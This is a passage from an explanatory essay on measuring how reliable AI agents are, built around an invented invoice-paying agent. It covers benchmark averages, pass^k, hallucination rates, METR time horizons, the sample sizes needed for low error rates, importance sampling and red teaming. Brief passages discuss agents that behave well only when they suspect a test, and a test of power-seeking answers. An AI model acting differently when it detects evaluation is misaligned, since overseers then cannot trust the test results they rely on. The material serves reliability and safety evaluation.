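Once the accounts department has chosen its limits, it must check whether an agent meets them. Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to get, since developers publish several with almost every new model. Most are averages. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, generally uses the share of attempts that succeed, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Even an accurate average can be no help in deciding whether an agent can work without review.

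### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of the tasks on a benchmark. Agent A fails the same tenth of the tasks every time. Agent B can do every task but has a one in ten chance of failing on any attempt. The department runs every task eight times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks with at least one success in eight runs | 90% | Over 99.99% |
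| Tasks with eight successes in eight runs | 90% | 43% |

The 43% is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times. The last row is a measure called pass^k, here with k = 8, which the customer-service benchmark τ-bench uses:

pass^k = average over all tasks of (chance of success on the task)^k

The row above it shows pass@k, a similar-looking metric that counts a task as passed if any of the k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best of several attempts, such as a hard proof that a computer can check. It doesn't suit paying invoices, because the agent gets only one attempt at each.

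On 10,000 different invoices, each agent makes about 1,000 wrong payments. But if every supplier sends a similar invoice each month, agent A pays the same tenth of suppliers incorrectly every time, while agent B makes at least one mistake with 57% of suppliers within eight months.

The two agents also need different safeguards. Once the department knows which suppliers agent A gets wrong, it can send their invoices to a clerk. Agent B's mistakes could be on any invoice, but the department could have it process each one twice before paying and send the clerk those where the two results differ. If the mistakes are independent, both results will be wrong only 1% of the time. Processing invoices twice would not help with agent A's mistakes.

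Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the research organisation METR, reports results for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

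### How reliable recent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failed tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
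| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher when the agent succeeds, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it does so |

Agent A scores 1, the maximum, on their metric for consistent outcomes, and agent B scores 0.64. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the metric is only useful alongside the average score.

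The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 τ-bench tasks in which the agent serves airline customers. They also reworded each instruction five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

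Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models can do a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

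The agents' confidence also came to match their success rates more closely, but that alone doesn't show which cases to send to a clerk. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet it is as confident in its failures as in its successes. Its confidence would help with choosing cases only if it were lower when the agent was wrong. The newer models had improved in this respect on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest had become worse.

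Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score but leave out safety. In their example, an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their formula would give it a safety score of 0.99 out of 1. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower it by only 0.0025. The researchers therefore treat safety as a separate constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't offset a decline in it.

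The safety score has a weaker form of the same problem, because it counts a severe violation only four times as much as a minor one, while a payment to a fraudster costs the invoice department 1,000 times as much as a late payment. The number of violations the agents committed at each severity would be more useful to the department. Severe violations were rare and the newest models broke fewer rules overall, but the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or a refund.

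The online leaderboard for these tests, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, still showed the same pattern in late November 2026. It also included a warning that an agent can be reliable on one kind of task and unreliable on another.

These results may not apply to the strongest models on sale in December 2026, which came out after the ones in the study. The study also used only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of the work agents do, and only one agent design on each. Even so, a buyer can't assume that a new model with a higher average score is also more consistent.

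In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they tested 14 models three times on each of 199 tasks, such as coordinating work across several office services. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average score, 81.4%, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed the largest share of tasks on all three attempts, 70.4%.

The researchers then made the agents' tools return errors at random. The share of tasks that agents passed at least once in three attempts stayed about the same, but the share they passed every time fell by up to 24 percentage points. The average success rate can fall much less. If the errors make agents fail one of three attempts on 24% of tasks they had always passed, the average drops by 8 points. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues, who compared average success with and without faults, found that agents cope well with broken tools. The tasks and faults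 in the two studies also differed.

Ye and colleagues also found that an AI model grading in the ordinary way, without full records of what the agent did, missed 44% of the safety violations they found using logs and fixed checks. An invoice agent that skips the confirmation call but happens to pay the right account would pass a test that checks only where the money went.

### Guessing

Many benchmarks give an agent the same zero for a wrong answer as for admitting that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that this encourages companies to train models to attempt every question. In the invoice department, passing an invoice to a clerk when the agent is unsure costs $4, while a wrong payment costs $2,000.

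Artificial Analysis tests for guessing with 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

It therefore covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In late 2026, leading models guessed wrongly on 4% to 59% of these. The table uses results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last three columns can be calculated from the first two if partly correct answers count as unanswered.

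| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | 17% | 83% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest average score but also by far the most wrong answers. If the questions were invoices, and clerks handled the unanswered ones without mistakes, a department that chose by average score would pick the most expensive of the three, at about $35,000 per 100 invoices compared with $4,400 for Argon.

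The 59% is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered more of the questions correctly, so high accuracy evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing when it lacks the answer.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less accurate. On an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% and its GPT-6 Astra had 51%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy did not fall.

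None of these rates predicts how many invoices an agent would get wrong. The questions are hard because Artificial Analysis removed those that most models could answer, and the models have to answer from memory, whereas an invoice agent can read the bank details in front of it. But the test shows that two models with similar average scores can behave very differently when they don't know the answer. The department should therefore include some invoices in its own test that nobody could pay correctly without asking a question, such as one with a missing page.

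### Mistakes in the answer key

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong, which makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Of the 50 airline tasks originally in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous instruction, according to a study that Rabanser and colleagues cite. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. On these, the agents were significantly more accurate than on the full set, and their confidence matched their results better.

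Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key matter little when a model fails 40% of its tasks, but they matter a great deal when the acceptable error rate is 1% or lower. Suppose a benchmark has 300 tasks and the wrong answer key for 2% of them. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would fail about nine tasks, and one with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail about six. Their scores would be 97% and 98%, even though the second agent makes a tenth as many errors, and chance could easily reverse the order.

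People may also stop looking into failures once they know that some come from errors in the benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous questions, which had been hiding real failures. On the corrected versions, the leading models of the time still got some simple problems wrong, including elementary school math word problems. The researchers also found previously unidentified kinds of problems that the models consistently struggled with.

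Models have improved a lot since then and may no longer make those mistakes. But as agents improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their recorded failures. The department can catch these errors in its own tests by having someone read every failure, which doesn't take long when there are only nine. It should also check some of the passes, in case the agent's answer and the key contain the same mistake.

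### How good a result has to be

An average also depends on what counts as a success. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 ratings of output from 41 language models on over 6,000 kinds of work task. The tasks involve at least some text and come from nearly every part of the US economy. People with experience of the job rated each result from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it.

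| Standard | Lowest rating | Share of results that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 7 | 60% |
| Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 8 | 49.7% |
| Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 9 | 27% |

The same results give a failure rate of 40%, 50% or 73%, depending on the standard. At the lowest standard, success also varied by type of work, from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. A law firm that relied on the overall success rate of 60% would overestimate success on legal tasks by about 10 percentage points.

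The figures combine models of different ages and sizes, so they understate what the best AI can do. On tasks of about an hour and a half, leading models improved from roughly 60% success in the spring of 2024 to over 70% by the autumn of 2025. If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at the lowest standard, which they regard as a fast scenario.

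Even 97% success would mean 3 failures in 100, many times the 0.25% that the invoice department calculated from its costs. But the two numbers measure different things. A result rated 5 is useful after some editing, and a clumsy letter to a supplier would count as a failure without costing anyone $2,000. A rater who sees only a convincing text may also miss a wrong figure in it and give it a high rating. To compare the ratings with an error limit, someone would have to sort the failures by severity.

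### Time horizons and the missing 99%

METR's time horizon is the best-known summary of what AI agents can do. METR gives agents about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself usually works faster.

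METR gives the curve as

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80%. The formula would also produce a number for 99%, but METR doesn't report it, and a comparison with a simpler model shows why. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of a task. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by h, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in every half-life. In this model,

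horizon at success rate p = h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

and the 99% horizon is always 1/69 of the 50% horizon. The table applies both formulas to Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in March 2026.

| Success rate | Longest task, by METR's curve | Longest task, with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
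| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |

At 99%, the two models differ by a factor of more than 30. The constant rate implies that the agent can be trusted with ten minutes of work, which is useful, but METR's curve implies only 19 seconds, which would hardly justify setting the agent up. The constant rate seems too optimistic for this agent, because it predicts a much longer 80% horizon than METR found. But METR's curve may be too pessimistic, since agents occasionally fail very easy tasks and a few such failures flatten the curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled. Although this change only improved the agent's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

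For another of its trial curves, METR assumed that an agent fails at least one task in 200 (0.5%), however short the task. METR based this loosely on research into how often people fail trivial tasks. If this assumption were true of the invoice agent, splitting the work into smaller pieces would never get its error rate down to 0.25%.

Better data could show which curve is right, but METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task length, more than it has in total. If the tasks are too similar, the test may not include the kind the agent would fail at in real use. The share of tasks with errors would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to conclude that every model's 99% horizon was zero. The tasks would also need to be very short, and METR says it is hard to design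 such tasks and to time people on them reliably.

The length of a task may also be a poor guide to reliability outside software. In the worker ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, a task ten times as long was only about 7 percentage points less likely to succeed. Their fitted curve gives a success rate of about 73% even for tasks that take a person one minute. Most of these failures must have causes other than length, so a company couldn't reach 99% by giving the models shorter tasks.

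### What averages are good for

Averages are popular for good reason. They take less work to measure than rare errors do. METR measures a new model with about 1,000 runs, which usually takes one or two weeks including the checks, and a few hundred tasks are enough to show a large improvement. Buyers can also compare models because every model faces the same tasks, whereas an error rate measured on one company's invoices is of little use to anyone else.

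METR also responds to the complaint that a 50% success rate is too low to matter. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. If METR is right, later agents will succeed 99% of the time at work that today's agents can do half the time.

This is a reasonable forecast, though the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. METR notes that its 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent, because both come from the same curve with only two adjustable numbers. Even if the trend holds, the length of the wait is uncertain. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon has to double about six times to reach the present 50% horizon. By METR's curve for Opus 4.6, it has to double about eleven times. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every six or seven months, six doublings would take about three years and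 eleven would take about six. At the faster pace of 2025, when horizons grew sixfold in nine months, six would take just under two years and eleven a little over three.

A department deciding whether to start using an agent this month needs to know how often the agent currently makes errors on that department's invoices, and a trend can't show this. METR says that some work, where errors do serious damage and are hard to spot, is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Paying invoices without review is probably this kind of work.

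Some benchmarks now score agents in ways that come closer to an error limit. In its data-analysis test, Artificial Analysis counts a question as passed only if the model answers it correctly in all five attempts. In AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 office tasks, an agent gets no credit for a task if it does something forbidden, however much of the work it completes.

But these scores are then averaged. If an agent breaks a serious rule in one of the 657 tasks, it loses at most 0.15 points out of 100 on AutomationBench-AA. That test makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis' overall index, so the agent's index score falls by less than 0.01 points. The department could use the index to narrow 30 agents down to three, but it would then have to test those three on its own invoices and count each kind of error separately. Even that may not be enough, because some companies' agents passed internal tests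 and then failed a customer.

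## How much testing a low error rate takes

When the accounts department found no errors in 300 invoices, it could conclude only that the agent's error rate was probably below about 1%. Testing a stricter limit takes proportionally more cases, and for the rarest errors it soon takes more than anyone can collect.

### The zero-failure rule

If an agent gets a share e of invoices wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n invoices right in a row is (1 − e)^n. An agent with an error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 299 invoices without a mistake. A department that sees 299 correct payments can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For any other limit, it sets the chance to 5% and solves for n:

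n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − e)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, this simplifies to

n ≈ 3 ÷ e, or e ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the agent makes one mistake during the test, the 3 becomes about 4.7. With two mistakes it becomes 6.3.

| Limit to show with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
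| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | About 6.3 million |

At 10,000 invoices a month, the department could test a limit of 0.1% in about nine days. Testing a limit of one in a million would take 25 years, and a single error would add more than 14 years. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 tasks for each band of task length, for the reason shown in the second row.

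Before testing starts, the department has to decide how many errors it will allow. If it plans to test 299 invoices, finds one error and then extends the test to 473, an agent with a 1% error rate has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Cases that count for less

The rule counts independent cases, and many tests contain fewer of these than they seem to. Suppose the department runs 30 invoices ten times each. If the agent always gives the same result for the same invoice, the 300 runs contain only 30 cases, and the error rate could be almost 10%. For results that are partly related, statisticians use the approximation

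effective number of cases = number of runs ÷ [1 + (runs per invoice − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same invoice, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 cases. A test without errors can't reveal ρ, because every result is the same, so the safe choice is to count each invoice once. Different invoices can be related too. If 300 invoices come from three suppliers that each use one layout, the test may reveal little about a fourth layout.

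Faulty grading also weakens a test. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) contrasts a tossed coin, whose result anyone can see, with a language model's output, which someone has to judge. If the grader catches only some of the errors, the rule becomes

highest error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × share of errors the grader catches)

In the study by Ye and colleagues, an AI grader missed 44% of safety violations. With a grader like that, 300 clean results show only that the error rate is below about 1.8%.

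### Why testing alone can't show the lowest rates

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, which is stricter than the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Software that just met their limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see that failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

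Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten the wait enough, because common bugs show up early and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failing on an input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

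Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a day in use, but testers can run ten inputs a second, the test takes about 16 months. The invoice agent partly fits this exception, because the department can run many copies at once. But testers need realistic inputs and have to judge every answer. Checking 3 million invoices at $4 each would cost $12 million, and the department would have to find 25 years' worth of invoices.

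Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no other knowledge should believe after software has run for t₀ hours without failing:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion without one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 safety standard recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate reliability this high.

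The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

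Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Waymo's driverless cars alone had driven nearly 275 million miles by June 2026.

Jones is right about the time, but a fleet that large is already in public use, so passengers and pedestrians bear the risk of the test. Kalra and Paddock asked whether developers could prove safety before selling the cars. The calculation also assumes that neither the cars nor the roads change. Strigini, whose reply Jones quotes, accepts that this assumption is normally false but finds the calculation useful because it shows how little a developer could claim even under ideal conditions.

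### Evidence besides test results

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. A Bayesian argument lets them combine their prior beliefs with the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes this approach to driverless cars, combining evidence from design and verification with the miles driven.

Suppose design reviews make the department 90% sure that its agent sends no more than one payment in a million to a thief, and leave a 10% chance that the real rate is one in 1,000. An agent that bad would have only a 5% chance of handling 3,000 invoices without paying a thief, so a clean test raises the department's confidence from 90% to 99.4%. But if the worse possibility is one in 100,000, even the bad agent would pass 97% of the time, and confidence stays at about 90%. The test can rule out a very bad agent, but almost all the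 evidence for one in a million still comes from the reviews.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers can often justify such strong beliefs. If a method has produced ten highly reliable programs in ten attempts, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next program an 11 in 12 chance of being highly reliable too. That leaves about an 8% chance that it won't be, even if it closely resembles the earlier ones.

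A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo uses one to decide whether its cars are ready, then uses its published crash data as a check. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes crash rates as one of several sources of growing confidence within the safety case.

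A safety case can divide an untestable claim into testable parts. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 comes with a forged letter about new bank details. The department shows 300 forgeries to the agent and another 300 to the clerks who telephone suppliers, and every forgery is caught. Each safeguard then probably misses at most one forgery in 100, so the two together should let through at most one fraudulent payment per 10 million invoices.

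This argument depends on the safeguards failing independently. If the forgeries that fool the agent also give a thief's telephone number, and the clerks call that number, both safeguards fail together and the rate could be one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in software. Programs that separate teams write for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

The department can also expose itself to risk gradually. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, applied to payments instead of hours, an agent that has made 10,000 payments without a serious error has a 91% chance of making the next 1,000 without one, but only a 50% chance for the next 10,000. The department could therefore let the agent handle a little more each month and cap what it can pay in a day. This works only if errors are found before the next increase. If suppliers take two months to notice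 a missing payment, the department may expand the agent's work before learning that earlier payments were missed. A new version of the model also makes the past record weaker evidence, since a change that fixes one fault can introduce another.

### Making rare failures common

A tester who knows where failures are likely can include more of those cases and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 comes from a supplier that has just merged with another, so that two bank accounts look correct. A random sample of 1,000 invoices would contain about one. The department instead tests 500 invoices from merged suppliers and 500 ordinary ones, and gives each a weight:

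weight = share of such invoices in real use ÷ share in the test

| Kind of invoice | Share in real use | Share in the test | Weight | Errors found | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a merged supplier | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated error rate is 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or one in 50,000. Finding ten such errors by random sampling would take about 500,000 invoices.

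The estimate depends on knowing how common merged suppliers are. If they send one invoice in 100, the error rate is ten times the estimate. It also depends on the tester having looked where the failures are. A single mistake on an ordinary invoice would have added 1.998 weighted errors, 100 times as much as the other ten mistakes together. Finding no mistakes in 500 ordinary invoices doesn't rule out an error rate of 0.6% on such invoices.

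Researchers now apply the method to language models, which can give different answers to the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely response. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

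To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity so that harmful answers became more common. They then weighted each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If a harmful answer has a chance of one in 10,000 in the original and one in ten in the altered version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

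However, each estimate applies to one exact wording. When the researchers rephrased a request without trying to trick the model, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who tests only the original wording could underestimate the risk by a factor of about 200,000. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to recognise harm.

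In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) went further by training an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish by other means. For a group of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in 5 million.

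The altered copy may find some routes to failure and miss others. Most estimates will then be too low, while an occasional sample from a neglected route will make one far too high. In the worst case, the search finds no failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs, so the estimate falls to zero. A developer could easily mistake this zero for an excellent result.

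Other recent methods find the dangerous cases in different ways:

- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the fact that models' failures follow patterns. It learns which questions a model is likely to get wrong and samples more of them. For models with error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for the rare event.
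- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach the event in steps. A tester might find the worst tenth of responses, search near the prompts that caused them for the worst tenth of those, and repeat. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000.

Eshra and colleagues used a stepwise search that needed as few as 200 responses and no access to a model's internals, so they could test how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote excessively long answers. The search suits length because an answer can be a little too long or much too long. It is harder to tell how close a model came to paying a thief, and the search doesn't work without a useful measure of near misses. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

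### Searching for failures

Stress testing, which AI developers often call red teaming, drops the weights and looks for failures. Suppose testers write 5,000 forged letters and 12 of them fool the invoice agent. The department has learned what to fix, but 12 in 5,000 is not the agent's error rate, because the testers kept changing their letters to find its weaknesses, and real thieves may send cruder or better forgeries.

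A search for failures that finds none is reassuring only if the testers are at least as resourceful as the people who will attack the system. A bridge that holds twice its normal load can be trusted with the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events that may look ordinary. They therefore regard stress testing as a way to find faults, not to measure reliability.

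### Forecasting from near misses

Another approach is to measure how close a system came to failing and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each test query's chance of producing a harmful output, even when none appeared. They then looked at how the highest of these chances grew with the number of queries.

If the chance is written as a power of ten, their model makes the exponent shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is three-quarters:

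| Queries | Chance of failure for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8, or 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−3.4, or about 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten riskiest queries in each test. Their main experiment used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Because measuring full answers took a lot of computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

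The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The researchers also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. In that test, forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

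These results are good enough to warn a developer of a problem that a small test missed, but a company that needs a rate below one in a million should want a forecast well below that. The method assumes that the trend among the riskiest test queries continues, so the forecast will be too low if a kind of request too rare to appear among 900 queries causes failures in some other way. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and they note that real attackers may change their requests in response to the model.

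### When real use differs from the test

All these methods can measure an error rate precisely on test cases that differ from the ones the system will meet in use. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by replaying real conversations from earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next response. They use the results to forecast how often the model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with what happens after release.

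*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But getting the direction right is much easier than showing that a rate is below a limit. Eshra and colleagues add that the method is less precise for rare events because it still has to observe them.

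Replaying real cases also helps with a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. If an agent follows the rules only when it suspects a test, 3 million clean results are no evidence of its error rate at work, and neither importance sampling nor extrapolation can correct for this. OpenAI's models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real ones, which was not true of traditional evaluations. Outside evaluators usually can't run such tests because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers keep users' conversations private.

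The accounts department could replay last year's invoices from its own records. It would have to restore the inbox, supplier list and ledger to their state on the day each invoice arrived. OpenAI's researchers found that the need for this kind of reconstruction makes agents with tools the hardest to simulate. If the agent then handled all 120,000 invoices without paying a thief, the department could claim a rate below one in 40,000 for invoices like last year's. Those invoices contain only the tricks thieves tried on human clerks, and thieves may try different ones once they know an agent is reading their letters.

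## Testing a system against a chosen limit

An agent that makes too many mistakes to work alone may still meet a limit if it passes doubtful cases to a person. The department then has to test the agent and its reviewers together. Their combined reliability is

reliability = share released × success rate of released cases + share reviewed × success rate of reviewed cases

Suppose the accounts department has chosen a limit of 20 misdirected payments in 10,000, or 0.2%. The agent assigns each payment a confidence score, pays the invoice if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a clerk for review. The table shows invented results for 10,000 invoices, with each review costing $4.

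| Confidence threshold | Agent pays | Agent misdirects | Clerks handle | Clerks misdirect | Total misdirected | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 8 | 88 | $8,000 |
| 95% | 6,000 | 30 | 4,000 | 12 | 42 | $16,000 |
| 99% | 3,000 | 2 | 7,000 | 17 | 19 | $28,000 |
| Clerks handle everything | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20 | 20 | $40,000 |

With a threshold of 95%, the combined reliability is 0.6 × 99.5% + 0.4 × 99.7%, or 99.58%, which is below the required 99.8%. A threshold of 99% meets the limit and costs $12,000 less than having clerks check every invoice.

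### Choosing a rule and testing it on fresh cases

A department that tries many thresholds and keeps the best one may have picked a lucky one. In READY, Chatrath and colleagues of the company Scale AI therefore separate the choice from the test:

1. They run the agent on development cases and calculate the reliability and cost of each threshold.
2. They choose the cheapest threshold that beats the target on those cases by a set margin.
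3. They freeze the threshold and apply it to held-out cases, which played no part in the choice.
4. The system qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If it fails, they can't adjust the threshold and test it on the same cases again.

The researchers tried this on 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the agent reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or report that data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous. The researchers used 375 audits to choose a threshold for each of 16 systems and the other 375 to test those thresholds. They assumed people would correctly judge 90% of the cases they received.

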